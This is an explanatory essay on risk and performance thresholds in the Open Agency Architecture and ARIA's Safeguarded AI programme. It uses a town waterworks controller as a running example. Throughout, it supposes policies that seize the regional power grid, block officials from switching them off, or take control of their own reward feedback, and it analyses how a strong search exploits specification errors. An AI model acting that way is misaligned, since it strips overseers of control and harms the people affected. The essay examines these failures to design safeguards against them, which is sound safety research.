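# Safety and Performance Thresholds in the Open Agency Architecture and ARIA's Safeguarded AI Programme

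## The proposal and the problem that thresholds were meant to solve

The Open Agency Architecture is a proposal for getting large and useful work out of very capable AI systems without having to trust them. An AI system searches for a plan inside a formal, human-checked model of the world. The plan goes into effect only if it comes with a proof that the chance of serious harm is low enough. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who publishes as "davidad" and had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter, outlined the design in December 2022. He later directed a similar £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists him as technical advisor.

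Anyone who wants to use such a design has to set one number for how much risk of harm people will accept and another for how well a plan must do its job.

### A stop-gap in separate parts

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, Dalrymple, writing as davidad, asked what kind of AI system could help end the "acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. This period is roughly the years in which somebody might build an AI that causes a global catastrophe. He called his plan a compromise, "motivated by short timelines and insufficient theoretical progress", and did not offer it as a lasting solution. In the discussion under the post, he wrote that he would rather have AIs that people could trust as something like virtuous moral agents, but feared that work on them would not succeed before somebody built artificial general intelligence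 (AGI).

Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023) is more concrete about what the system would do. People would specify that no catastrophe occurs, and perhaps add a few "bounded constructive tasks like supplying clean water". That would give humanity time to work on the harder question of what it would want on reflection. Thresholds make sense here only because the aim is modest. An engineer can work out how much clean water a town needs, but no one could set such a figure for everything humans value.

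The architecture separates three kinds of work: modelling the world and recording what people want, planning against that model, and acting in real time. Dalrymple's example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans its moves in games such as Go using a model it has learned. He guessed that it could still beat GPT-4 at Go, so separating the parts need not reduce capability. People can't interpret MuZero's model, though, and Dalrymple wanted one they could understand as they understand existing science. He did not expect them to understand the plans, since even in a world as simple as Go, the best strategy is too complex for humans to follow. So people audit the model and the requirements, and a machine checks the plan.

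*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, credits the architecture's name and many of its high-level ideas to the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler contrasts a single opaque agent, which forms and carries out its own plans, with an "open agency" that works more like an organisation. Some models draft many plans, others criticise and compare them, and separate systems carry out the chosen steps under schedules and budgets. Any of these roles may still go to an extremely capable model. Dalrymple kept the division of roles but demanded a formal proof where Drexler relies on a variety of independent critics.

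Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had objected to Drexler that dividing the work only dodges the problem. He argued that either the parts are too weak to matter, or one of them has enough general intelligence to bring back the whole difficulty of alignment. Dalrymple more or less conceded the second possibility. He answered that the planner is the part with "enough AGI", and that formal specifications, with proofs that they are met, direct it at the right objective. A very strong search is therefore central to the design, and a great deal depends on what people ask it to search for.

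### The terms, for a town's water supply

A town council might want an AI system to run its treatment works, pumps and water tower. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the second version of ARIA's programme thesis, lists water and wastewater operations among its example applications.

The system needs a *policy*, a rule that maps what the system has observed (the water level in the tower, pressure and chlorine readings, the hour) to what it does next (pump speeds, the chlorine dose). The policy is usually a neural network.

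The *world-model* is a formal description of how the waterworks and the town change, including in response to those actions. One line of it might be

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + u_t - d_t$$

where $V_t$ is the volume in the tower at hour $t$, $u_t$ is what the pumps add during that hour and $d_t$ is what the town draws. A usable model would need many more lines, for the decay of chlorine, for failing pumps, for ageing pipes. Running it forward produces trajectories, each of them one complete course of events over, say, a summer.

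A *safety specification* states formally which trajectories are unacceptable. The council might rule out every summer in which the chlorine at some tap exceeds the legal limit or excess pressure bursts a main. These conditions describe the town rather than the neural network's outputs, which is why *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) says a world-model is necessary. Without one, people can verify how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but not what the outputs lead to. No policy will reduce the probability of a bad summer to zero, so the council has to set the highest probability at which it would still switch the policy on, here called the *safety bar*.

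Probabilities have to come from somewhere, and for some events nobody has a good one. Suppose the policy violates the specification with probability 0.1% in an ordinary summer and 2% in a drought, when the pumps run hard and the ground shifts around the pipes. Hydrologists will commit themselves only to saying that the chance of a drought, $q$, lies between 5% and 20%. The probability of a violation is then

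$$0.001(1-q) + 0.02q$$

which comes to about 0.2% at one end of the range and 0.48% at the other. A *credal set* keeps the whole range. It is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and a guarantee must hold for all of them. The policy clears a safety bar of 0.5%. It fails a bar of 0.3%, even though a council that trusted the optimistic figure would have passed it. Economists call uncertainty of this sort, to which nobody can attach a single probability, *Knightian*. Dalrymple's December 2022 post uses the term "infra-Bayesian" for the world-model, after a theory by Vanessa Kosoy, but he explains in a footnote that he mostly means credal sets. Kolly and Segerie add a caution: the method copes with known unknowns and does nothing about possibilities that never occurred to anyone.

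The last term is the *proof certificate*, data that lets a simple and trusted program check that a claimed property holds. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, wants certificates because they allow a powerful black-box system to do the hard work of finding a proof while nobody has to take its word for the result. One family, barrier certificates, shows how this can work. Along with the policy, the AI system supplies a function $B$ that gives every state of the waterworks a number. The checker confirms three things:

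- $B$ is never negative.
- $B$ is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- Under the policy, the average value of $B$ an hour later is never higher than its value now, whichever distribution in the credal set is the right one.

If $B$ is 0.004 at the start, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.4%. If that probability were higher, the average of $B$ would have to exceed 0.004 at some point, which the third condition rules out. Finding a suitable $B$ may take extraordinary ingenuity, but checking one takes much less, and people can verify the checker itself.

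The proof covers only the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably satisfies its specification in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ over $n$ steps. If $\epsilon$ is one in 100,000 per hour, this lower bound is about 92% over a year. A certificate can therefore state a much higher probability of safety than the town should believe, and a safety threshold of 0.5% means little if the model is ten times more likely than that to be wrong.

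### What goes wrong with the highest score

So far the council has said only what it will not accept. It also wants water, but the natural instruction, to score each policy and choose the best, can select a policy that fails to deliver it. Suppose the score is the share of gauge readings in the right range. Running the works well earns a high score, but so does maintaining the mains around the gauges perfectly while the outlying streets run dry. A weak search would probably never find the second policy, but a strong one will, and will choose it if it scores even slightly higher.

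Choosing the policy with the highest score amplifies even random scoring errors. If a hundred policies are equally good and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error, the winner is the policy whose error raises its score most. On average, that score overstates the policy's merit by two and a half standard deviations. With a million policies, it does so by almost five standard deviations. An answer to the LessWrong question *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?* describes a worse case, in which a score that is approximately right in familiar situations leads to ruin because the maximizer moves the world out of those situations. Dalrymple and colleagues cite experiments and theory on the gap between what people specify and what they intend. They also raise the possibility that a system rewarded through human feedback could get the most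 reward by seizing control of the feedback.

Maximizing a score would be dangerous even if the score were perfectly specified. Suppose the score is 1 if the taps run all summer and 0 if they fail, so that the search looks for the highest probability of success. A well-run waterworks might reach 97%. A spare pump would raise that figure, but so would authority over the regional power grid, since blackouts stop pumps, and so would making sure that no official could ever switch the controller off. In his August 2023 list, Dalrymple makes the general point that in an uncertain world, one can always raise the probability of a desired outcome by gaining power. Each further gain in probability may be tiny, but a maximizer will pursue even a one-in-a-million increase if nothing in the score counts against it.

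"Always" is too strong for a controller that can only set pump speeds, because no sequence of pump speeds takes over a power grid. Drexler also thinks that single agents can be unproblematic for narrow tasks. The argument applies when a policy can act on much of the world, as Dalrymple's top-level policy would have to in order to end the acute risk period. The score could penalize power, but then somebody must define power and set the size of the penalty, and a strong search will also favor policies that exploit mistakes in that definition.

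### Stopping at good enough

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics, named a different rule. He thought that economists credited people with far too much calculation. As Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* summarises his view, information is costly and many consequences are unknowable, so people "satisfice" instead of maximizing. A satisficer sets a level, looks through the options and accepts one that reaches it. Simon had published the idea by 1947 and the word by 1956. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) considered how an organism making a choice may simplify its picture of a situation to bring it "within the range of its computing capacity".

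Simon's chooser stops because further search would take too much effort, not for safety. The AI system in Dalrymple's design could easily continue, but it is stopped because further search might turn up something unsafe. On this approach, the council would accept any policy with at least a 95% probability of keeping the taps running all summer. This minimum probability is the *performance bar*.

The rule has a serious flaw. A policy that takes over the power grid also clears 95%, so the rule accepts it. The search will probably return an ordinary policy if those are much easier to find, but this is not guaranteed. One proposed repair is quantilization, in which the system picks at random from the better-scoring part of a range of ordinary actions, so that drastic ones stay rare. Another is to set a separate limit on harm.

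Dalrymple himself proposed in December 2022 that the system select a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no alternative would make some people better off without making others worse off. In August 2023 he asked for a plan that maximizes a score with a ceiling. Neither proposal simply adopts satisficing, but the ceiling brings maximizing close to it, because every plan that reaches the ceiling gets the same top score.

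### Why a limit on harm is not enough

A limit on harm can be useful even without a full account of what people value. In a comparison that Kolly and Segerie attribute to Dalrymple, someone with no deep understanding of music can still be confident that their hearing is safe as long as the sound stays below 80 decibels. But silence also meets that limit. Similarly, a controller that never starts the town's pumps satisfies the safety specification, because it never overdoses the water or bursts a main, but it also supplies no water.

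The council could add dry taps to its list of harms, so the line between the two thresholds depends partly on what it chooses to list. In the discussion under the December 2022 post, Dalrymple wanted one formal property that would limit some of the most important bad things and also secure "some baseline minimum of good things", such as enough resources for everyone's previous standard of living.

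The council still has a good reason to fix both numbers. If it sets only the safety bar and asks for the best performance that clears it, the search will keep raising performance until it reaches the limit set by that bar, and will benefit from any mistake in the safety specification that permits a little more. A commenter on the December 2022 post raised this worry about the whole plan, writing that whatever can find the policy is also "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". With a performance bar, finding such a mistake gains nothing once a policy has reached the required level. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely for much the same reason, "to relieve optimisation pressure".

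Written out for a credal set $K$, a safety bar $p$ and a performance bar $s$, the council would be looking for any policy with

$$\sup_{P \in K} P(\text{violation}) \le p \quad \text{and} \quad \inf_{P \in K} P(\text{success}) \ge s$$

that is, a policy whose worst-case risk is low enough and whose worst-case performance is high enough. There may be no such policy. The council then has to accept more risk, ask for less, or pay for better pumps and better data, and the search cannot make that decision for it. Mistakes in the two numbers also have different costs. A lax safety bar lets harm through, while a strict one may mean that no policy ever leaves the computer. A low performance bar yields a controller that nobody wants, and a very high one sends the search back towards the power grid.

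Six documents carry the history of these two numbers:

- December 2022: *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, Dalrymple's first outline. In March 2024 he added a note calling it largely outdated.
- April 2023: the longer explanation by Kolly and Segerie.
- August 2023: Dalrymple's list of core problems, with its cap on the task score at a set probability. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* still bases its catalogue of "orthodox" problems on it.
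- February 2024: the first version of Dalrymple's programme thesis for ARIA, with a safety bar written as a formula.
- May 2024: *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, seventeen authors in all.
- May 2026: the second version of the thesis, by Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director.

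## December 2022 to April 2023: the first versions of the design

In December 2022, Dalrymple (davidad) posted his first outline of the design, which follows a policy from a scientific model to the policy's use in the world. He called the outline an early draft and said he grew less sure of the details as he added more of them. On 19 April 2023, Kolly and Segerie published a longer account, drawing on their conversations with him, that fills in several of the steps. Both accounts allow for a safety threshold and a performance threshold but don't set either one.

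### From a model to a working policy

AI systems first draft the world-model piece by piece. For the waterworks, they would write equations for the pumps, the pipes and the decay of chlorine, and engineers would review each piece much as programmers review each other's code. Other AI systems, which Dalrymple called elicitors, help people express what they want in the model's formal terms. Some of these tools search for scenarios that the current model allows but that would astonish an expert. They also search for scenarios that meet every written requirement but that people would hate, such as a summer in which the chlorine readings are perfect because everyone has left town.

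Model-based reinforcement learning then produces the policies by training a neural network through trial and error inside the model instead of in the town. The reward combines people's formal preferences, and repeating the training with different weights on those preferences produces a collection of policies. Kolly and Segerie add that language models would supply rough first ideas, because reinforcement learning had clear limits at the time. MuZero, for instance, could not handle the board game Stratego.

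During training, each policy goes through what davidad called "pessimized rollouts". The simulator looks for the summers in which the current policy does worst, choosing the most damaging drought or pump failure that the credal set allows, whereas an ordinary simulator would draw a summer at random. It searches by branch and bound, which means that it divides the possible summers into groups, calculates a limit on how bad things can get in each group, drops the groups whose limit is harmless and divides the rest again. AI systems may guess where to divide first. They don't have to be trusted, because a poor guess wastes computing time but can't produce a false limit. The model-checking that proves a bound for a trained policy relies on the same principle.

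Next, a "bargaining solver" works out how much each stakeholder would gain from each policy and selects one. The stakeholders receive a report on that policy and another on where the world is heading without it. They decide, perhaps by weighted majority vote, whether to deploy the policy. Kolly and Segerie also place interpretability work and attempts to break the policy at this stage. They thought that a working proof might make interpretability unnecessary for preventing an existential catastrophe, but Dalrymple expected at least one stakeholder to insist on some interpretability work.

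The deployed policy makes broad decisions. It might decide how much water each district needs today and leave each valve to a narrower policy trained for that job. Kolly and Segerie suggest a time limit of perhaps a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow ones. The top-level policy writes the reward functions for the narrow ones, which reintroduces maximizing at a lower level. *Thinking about maximization and corrigibility*, an essay from April 2023, treats this as a general problem and calls it passing the buck. The essay lists Dalrymple's sketch among the promising ideas for safer optimization, but argues that a cautious way of choosing plans helps only as far as it replaces some of the maximizing. A system could choose cautiously from a list of human-like plans and still pick one that involves writing a powerful maximizer. In Dalrymple's design, the short time limits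 on the narrow policies are one defence against this.

### What has to be true

davidad rested the plan on four hypotheses:

- Scientific sufficiency: people can build a model accurate enough for ending the acute risk period and still understand all of it. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple thought this would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.
- Deontic sufficiency: there are features of a course of events that people can understand and that, if kept in order, make existential safety very likely.
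- Model-checking feasibility: a checker can prove useful bounds on what a trained network does, and can do so soon enough that a sufficiently strong coalition prefers this route.
- Time-bounded optimization: training can produce policies that perform well over a fixed period without locking anything in beyond it, for instance because the reward turns negative once a policy overruns.

Dalrymple was "pretty confident" of the last and found the others plausible. If any of them failed, he wrote, the failure would be detectable before deployment, and the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". His claim is convincing for model-checking, since a policy without a proof would not be deployed. It is less convincing for the first two, because a proof can be valid even if the model omits some mechanism or the list of features omits some harm. The people and AI systems searching for surprising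 or hateful courses of events would have to notice the gap, and no theorem guarantees that they will.

A safety bar also needs a stated duration, because its meaning depends on how long the policy runs. In December, Dalrymple imagined that the founding coalition might limit the top-level policy to some number of decades. By April, Kolly and Segerie reported that he was optimistic about features that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody found a better solution, and they warned that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. A 1% chance of disaster may look tolerable for a single week that ends the danger, but if the coalition renews the policy every week and the risks are independent, the chance reaches about 41% within a year.

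### Features that stop at zero

The safety side of the December design depends on the features in the second hypothesis. Each one gives a whole trajectory a number between minus infinity and 0, where 0 is best. For the waterworks, one feature might be

$$f(\tau) = \min\big(0,\; L - c_{\max}(\tau)\big)$$

where $\tau$ is one complete summer, $L$ is the legal limit for chlorine in milligrams per litre and $c_{\max}$ is the highest concentration that reaches any tap. Every summer within the limit scores exactly 0, and a policy earns nothing extra for staying far below it. A summer that goes one milligram over scores −1, and a mass poisoning scores far lower. Because the feature takes in the entire summer, weeks of good water can't average out one hour of overdosing.

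davidad asked two things of such features. Values near 0 must imply a high probability of existential safety. It must also be feasible, with high probability and with technology within the reach of science, to bring all of them up to 0. The second condition excludes requirements so strict that no real policy could meet them. Dalrymple left "near" and "high" in words. With $\delta$ for how far below 0 a feature may fall and $p$ for the safety bar, one could write the condition on a policy as

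$$\inf_{P \in K} P\big(f_i(\tau) \ge -\delta \text{ for every } i\big) \ge 1 - p$$

A model-checker could prove this, but it could not prove that humanity survives whenever the features stay near 0. People have to judge that. If the proof gives a 99.5% chance that the features stay near 0, and people correctly put the chance of survival in that case at 99%, the overall guarantee is about 98.5%. Tightening the proof to 99.99% raises the guarantee only to about 99%, so past a certain point a stricter safety threshold adds almost no safety unless the features also improve.

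For the features themselves, Dalrymple looked to work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on the boundaries of living things and other agents. Kolly and Segerie describe the idea in terms of Markov blankets, the sets of variables through which the inside of something, such as a person's body, interacts with everything outside it. Most of the requirements would forbid the AI system from breaking through such boundaries. Dalrymple expected this to cover deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because a tumour grows inside the boundary and a policy that crossed the boundary to treat it would violate the rule. He thought it quite plausible that a suitable property exists, because it could lie anywhere between capturing everything humanity would endorse on reflection and only requiring the system not to kill everyone.

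According to a footnote to the December post, only the effects of the policy's own actions on the features would count while it is still building planetary-scale infrastructure. Without this exception, wars and epidemics already under way would push the features below 0 whatever the policy did. Once the exception lapses, harm from other sources also counts, including harm from other people's AI systems, so the safety specification then sets the policy a large task as well as a list of prohibitions.

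The certificate in Kolly and Segerie's account is a proof that all the requirements hold with a probability inside a stated interval. A credal set produces such an interval. In the drought example, the probability of a violation ran from about 0.2% to 0.48%, so the certificate would put the probability that the requirements hold between 99.52% and 99.8%. Only the lower end matters for safety, and the pipeline has no separate step for deciding how high it must be. The stakeholders' vote comes closest, and they have the report on the status quo when they vote. This suggests a relative standard, in keeping with Dalrymple's original question, in which the system's own risks had only to be no worse than the status quo. A coalition that saw a 10% chance of catastrophe in doing nothing might accept a certified 99%, but the same people might refuse it if the status quo were less dangerous.

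### Adequate performance, then the best bargain

davidad put some of the required performance into the specification as a "baseline minimum of good things". He compared formal properties of this kind to laws, and credited the bright lines that laws draw with much of the reduction in bad things over human history. In the April account, most of the requirements are prohibitions, but a few describe the "pivotal process", the job that ends the acute risk period. Kolly and Segerie mention possibilities for this process as different as "nanobots everywhere" and a very persuasive chatbot. Since the certificate covers everything in the specification, a minimum of this sort would amount to a performance threshold backed by a proof.

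Kolly and Segerie also set a minimum level of performance for model-checking, which begins once the trained agent "achieves adequate performance". They don't put a figure on "adequate". The rule looks like a way to save effort, since proving anything about a large network takes a lot of computation and there is little point in doing it for a controller that can't yet fill the water tower. Adequate performance alone doesn't get a policy accepted. A sceptical reviewer of their post suggested a more demanding test of usefulness: the method should at least be able to build and run a provably safe robot factory. The reviewer thought it quite implausible that it could.

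After this minimum comes the bargaining solver, and the solver does not stop at good enough. Suppose the waterworks serve households and farms, and the search has found three policies:

| Policy | Gain for households | Gain for farms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| C | 9.0 | 3.0 |

If both groups regard 5 as enough, a satisficer could choose A. A solver that must return a Pareto-optimal policy can't, because B is better for households and no worse for farms, so it has to choose between B and C. The December post does not name a rule for that choice. The best-known rule, John Nash's, selects the policy with the largest product of the gains, which here is B (39 against 27). Even a tiny improvement would rule B out too. If the search later found a policy worth 6.5001 to households and 6.0 to farms, B would no longer be Pareto-optimal.

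Training also pushes toward a Pareto-optimal policy. When every stakeholder's weight is positive, the policy with the highest weighted total is Pareto-optimal, since any change that helped somebody and hurt nobody would raise the total. The first version of the design therefore limits harm and may require a minimum of good, but it still requires a Pareto-optimal choice among the policies that remain.

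Bargaining itself offers some protection. A policy that seized the regional power grid to gain an extra 0.0001 for households would hurt the region's other electricity users. If those users are included in the bargain and have recorded a preference about it, the seizure no longer counts as an improvement that harms no one. The protection is only as complete as the list of stakeholders and their recorded preferences. Kolly and Segerie ask whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, companies or future generations, and how anyone would weigh them. Dalrymple still saw a political advantage in bargaining, because powerful parties who knew how a coalition would share the benefits would have less reason to race each other.

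In a separate discussion, about training language models, davidad did describe a rule closer to satisficing. Developers often train such models to earn a high reward from human raters, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. OpenAI's InstructGPT added the reward and the penalty together in fixed proportions. Dalrymple considered a different arrangement, in which every answer must clear a reward threshold and, subject to that, the new model must stay as close to the old one as possible. The usual measure of distance between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p$ is the old model's distribution over answers, $A$ is the set of answers that clear the threshold and $q$ is any distribution confined to $A$, then

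$$D(q \,\|\, p) = D\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid A)\big) + \log\frac{1}{p(A)}$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, and the first is 0 only when $q$ equals $p(\cdot \mid A)$. So the best solution is to sample from the old model and throw away every answer that falls short.

The last term also measures how far the new model has to move from ordinary behaviour to meet the threshold. The distance is about 10 bits if one answer in a thousand clears the threshold, and about 20 bits if one in a million does. The December pipeline does not contain this rule, but a similar calculation for a policy in the Open Agency Architecture would show how far each rise in the performance bar forces the system away from ordinary plans. Dalrymple warned that the rule would be hard to train, because the model would collapse onto a few high-scoring answers before the pull towards the old model took effect.

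### Strawberries on a plate

A commenter under the December post restated part of the plan using a stock puzzle from AI alignment. The task is to have a powerful AI system put two strawberries on a plate that are identical cell for cell, though not molecule for molecule, and do nothing else. It is easy to state, but nobody could do it without new technology. On this version of the plan, people first write a model with many levels, from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates. They interpret it cautiously, as a credal set that they hope contains something close to reality. An untrusted system then has to find a policy and a proof of one statement about it:

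$$\inf_{P \in K} P(\text{two such strawberries and no other high-level effect}) \ge s$$

The commenter asked only for a "pretty-high" $s$.

Requiring the statement to hold in every model is meant to catch hidden schemes. Suppose a policy grows the strawberries by a process that is harmless in one model of the chemistry but spreads beyond the laboratory in another. The policy satisfies the statement with probability 99% in the first model and 2% in the second. Someone who averaged the two, giving the second model a weight of 1%, would get 98% and approve the policy. The theorem requires a high probability in both models, so the policy fails. The commenter's key hope was that for any hostile AI system, at least one model in the set would reveal what the system was trying to hide.

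The set of models can also be too pessimistic. If it included models in which the random motion of heat happened to smash the plate, no policy could pass, so each model has to treat such accidents as rare. The set must be wide enough to expose every scheme but narrow enough for an honest policy to pass, and the commenter told Dalrymple that "a bunch of the work is being done" by the assumption that such a set exists.

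Using a single number for everything creates another difficulty, because the theorem doesn't distinguish between failing to produce the strawberries and causing a catastrophe. If $s$ is 95%, the theorem allows a 5% chance of some other high-level effect, which might be the end of the world. If $s$ is 99.9999%, the strawberries must be produced with the same reliability, and a real laboratory drops plates more often than that. Two inequalities, like the town council's, avoid this problem. One could allow a 5% chance of no strawberries, and the other a one-in-a-million chance of any other high-level effect.

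The commenter also expected that, if the idea worked, there would be a minimal toy example in which the only policies that satisfied the theorem would be doing a new and milder kind of optimization, "neither meliorization nor satisfaction". Meliorization ordinarily means continuing to improve on what one has. The remark is puzzling at first because the theorem has exactly the form of a satisficing rule. Every policy that reaches $s$ passes, and the theorem does not rank them. Anything new about the optimization would therefore have to be in which policies can pass.

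Without the words "no other high-level effect", a policy would only have to reach probability $s$ in every model. If $s$ is 95%, an ordinary laboratory passes because it produces the strawberries with probability 96% in every model. A policy that takes over the country's laboratories and police also passes, with 99.99% in every model, because control is useful whichever theory of chemistry is right. A bolder method that reaches 99.9% in one model but 60% in another fails. Checking many models therefore excludes the bolder method but not the takeover, and may even favour the takeover. Only the clause about other effects excludes a takeover, provided that the model represents it as an effect. If the theorem produces mild optimization, most of the mildness comes from that clause.

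According to the commenter, Dalrymple agreed that a toy example should be possible and had it on his list of things to demonstrate. Kolly and Segerie's roadmap scheduled a toy "infra-Bayesian 'Super Mario'" for the third quarter of 2023, followed by electricity grids. Two years later, one of the two reviewed the project, wrote "Nope" beside that item and named the complete lack of prototypes as the main concern. A reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy could not work out what such a game would be, and reported that Kosoy couldn't either. ARIA later invited proposals for prototypes in video games. Even a successful prototype would fall short of the commenter's example unless it showed that every policy able to pass was mild.

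### Searching for the policy

The commenter, who was explaining the plan rather than defending it, listed some obvious difficulties. One was that finding such a policy "is essentially the task of building and aligning an AGI". Whatever invents the technology for the strawberries must be extremely capable, and it does this work before any certificate exists. Kolly and Segerie also judge that the plan needs very capable AI, beyond the level at which AI can write publishable machine-learning papers. They regard that level as the threshold for AI that improves itself. In their view, the plan therefore needs strong international coordination before it can even begin.

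Dalrymple had anticipated a version of this objection. One of the questions he posted under his own proposal was about Soares's criticism of Drexler, which included the charge that such plans try to "route around" the central problems. Dalrymple answered that he would accept the charge if the central problem was defined as building a system to which humanity would happily defer forever. He wrote that humanity would need something like that in the long run to avoid wasting an astronomical amount of value.

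One commenter in the thread rejected that definition as too ambitious. The commenter described the central problem as building a system that gains a great deal of understanding that people lack, in whatever fields an impressive task requires, without killing them, and said Dalrymple's plan would have to do this somewhere, probably while building the world-model. The commenter also warned of "shell games with the generator of large effects on the world", in which a plan keeps moving the dangerous ability from one component to another without making it safe.

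In response, davidad separated science from engineering. Building the model would mostly consolidate what scientists already know, with some patching where an AI system could deduce that the real dynamics must differ from the best existing theory. The system would gain engineering understanding during planning, and there he did want ingenuity much faster than any human's. This distinction responds to the charge of shell games by locating the dangerous ability in the planner, but the planner would still be running a very strong search.

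Dalrymple's defences against that search mostly apply to its output. A model-checker examines the whole network, including the parts that no human can interpret, so it could rule out harmful behaviour whether the cause was deception, a badly learned goal or something nobody had named. The proof is relative to the specification, as he noted, and it covers what the policy would do once deployed. He partly addressed the search itself in a footnote, where he wrote that the central optimizer learns about the world only from the formal model. This gives the optimizer less information to use if it tries to influence the people or machines around it. But the plan requires a model rich enough to end the acute risk period, so the model must contain a great deal of information about those people and machines. Neither threshold helps at this stage, because both apply to the finished policy.

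## August 2023: capping the task score at a set probability

The December 2022 design asked for a Pareto-optimal bargain, so its search could always gain by finding something slightly better. Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems*, from August 2023, adds a stopping point to the search as part of its answer to the fifth problem, instrumental convergence. This is the tendency of very different goals to make the same intermediate steps useful, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown.

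### A maximum that a search can reach

Dalrymple, though worried about maximizing, first asks for a task for which it is "tractable to search for a plan that actually maximizes the score function". If the score has a ceiling, the search can stop once it finds a plan that provably reaches it. If the score is instead the amount of clean water delivered, with no ceiling, a search can never be sure that it has found the best plan, and more pumps, money and authority will always help.

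The score depends on a performance metric, which assigns a number to one complete course of events. Dalrymple wants this metric to be bounded at both ends, or binary. The lower bound matters as much as the upper one. Suppose the waterworks' metric counts an extraordinary flood as minus a trillion. Even if the flood has only a one-in-a-billion chance, it lowers the average by a thousand, which may be more than everything else the controller could achieve. The search would then favor making the flood slightly less likely over almost anything else. With a metric that runs from 0 to 1, no single event can dominate the average in this way.

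The metric should also cover whole trajectories, including the system's own actions, because otherwise "the ends may always justify the means". If the council scored only the water level on 31 August, a controller could cut off half the town for a month and still finish with a full tower. Scoring every hour of the summer fixes that. The metric also needs to include the controller's actions because, if it spent July trying and failing to guess passwords for the power grid, the town would be unaffected and the attempt would appear only in the record of its commands.

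### Putting the ceiling on the probability

A binary metric still leaves the incentive to gain power. Write $X$ for the metric, with $X = 1$ if the taps run all summer and $X = 0$ if they don't. The average value of $X$ under a policy $\pi$ is its probability of success:

$$E_\pi[X] = P_\pi(\text{success})$$

The bound on $X$ limits how good a single summer can be, but a search that maximizes this average will still favor a plan that seizes the power grid if that raises the average from 98% to 99.9%.

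Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar conclusion about agents that maximize expected utility. Tarsney's model has finitely many outcomes, so utilities are bounded and can all lie between 0 and 1, but power is still somewhat useful for most goals that such an agent might have. Tarsney also proves that many options can't be ranked by power unless one knows the agent's goals, so the tendency to pursue power often predicts little. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, and Dalrymple's top-level policy is closer to that position than a pump controller is.

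Lowering the value of a good summer doesn't help either. If success counts as 0.98 instead of 1, every policy's average falls by the same 2% and the ranking stays as it was. Dalrymple therefore caps the probability itself, at "a reasonable probability, e.g. 98%". The search maximizes

$$S(\pi) = \min\big(P_\pi(\text{success}),\ 0.98\big)$$

If any policies reach a 98% probability of success, they all tie for first place, and the rule accepts the same policies as a satisficer with a 98% performance threshold. If none do, the cap has no effect, and the rule picks the policy with the highest probability of success, as the old rule did.

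The order of capping and averaging matters. A commenter on Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a LessWrong post about agents that make paperclips, compared capping the average number of paperclips at nine with averaging a number already capped at nine. Under the first rule, a $10^{-100}$ chance of producing $10^{101}$ paperclips is good enough, because the average is ten. Under the second rule it is not, because even $10^{101}$ paperclips count as only nine. Dalrymple's list needs both a bounded metric, which excludes such gambles, and a cap on the probability, which removes the reward for raising it from 98% to 99.9%.

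The resulting rule isn't expected-utility maximization for any utility function. Suppose policy A is certain to succeed and policy B succeeds with probability 98%. Under the cap they tie. Now suppose an earthquake has a 50% chance of wrecking the pumps before summer, whichever policy the council chooses. A then succeeds with probability 50% and B with 49%, and the capped rule prefers A. An expected-utility maximizer that was indifferent between A and B would still be indifferent, because the earthquake has the same probability and result under both. The independence axiom of expected-utility theory requires this, and the capped rule violates it.

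Because of this violation, the rule gives different answers depending on when it is applied. Suppose a severe drought comes in 1% of summers and no ordinary measure can keep the taps running through it. A policy that succeeds in 99.5% of all other summers succeeds in 98.5% overall, so it gets full marks even though it fails in a drought. But a controller that recalculated its capped score in the middle of a drought would find its chance of success close to zero. With the cap far out of reach, seizing the power grid would look attractive again. In his replies under the list, Dalrymple places the score in policy optimization, a late stage of training that comes before deployment. A deployed policy that only carries out what the search found has no reason to resort to such measures after bad luck, but one that replans every hour might.

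Dalrymple's one example of a binary metric is whether a "catastrophe" occurred. For that metric, the cap has the same weakness as the single number in the strawberry theorem. If success means only that no catastrophe happens, a plan with a 2% chance of catastrophe scores as well as one with a 0.01% chance. The list also requires a formal check that the plan satisfies a safety specification, but it is unclear whether the 98% applies to the task, to safety or to both.

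### An invented example

Suppose a search has found only two policies for the waterworks. The modest policy runs the pumps well and keeps a spare pump. The power-seeking policy takes control of the regional grid and succeeds with probability 0.9999. The numbers are invented, and the last row of the table changes one of them.

| Case | Modest policy's score | Power-seeking policy's score | Result |
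|---|---|---|---|
| No cap; modest policy succeeds with probability 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.9999 | Power-seeking policy wins |
| Cap at 0.98; modest policy succeeds with probability 0.981 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Tie |
| Cap at 0.98; modest policy succeeds with probability 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | Power-seeking policy wins |

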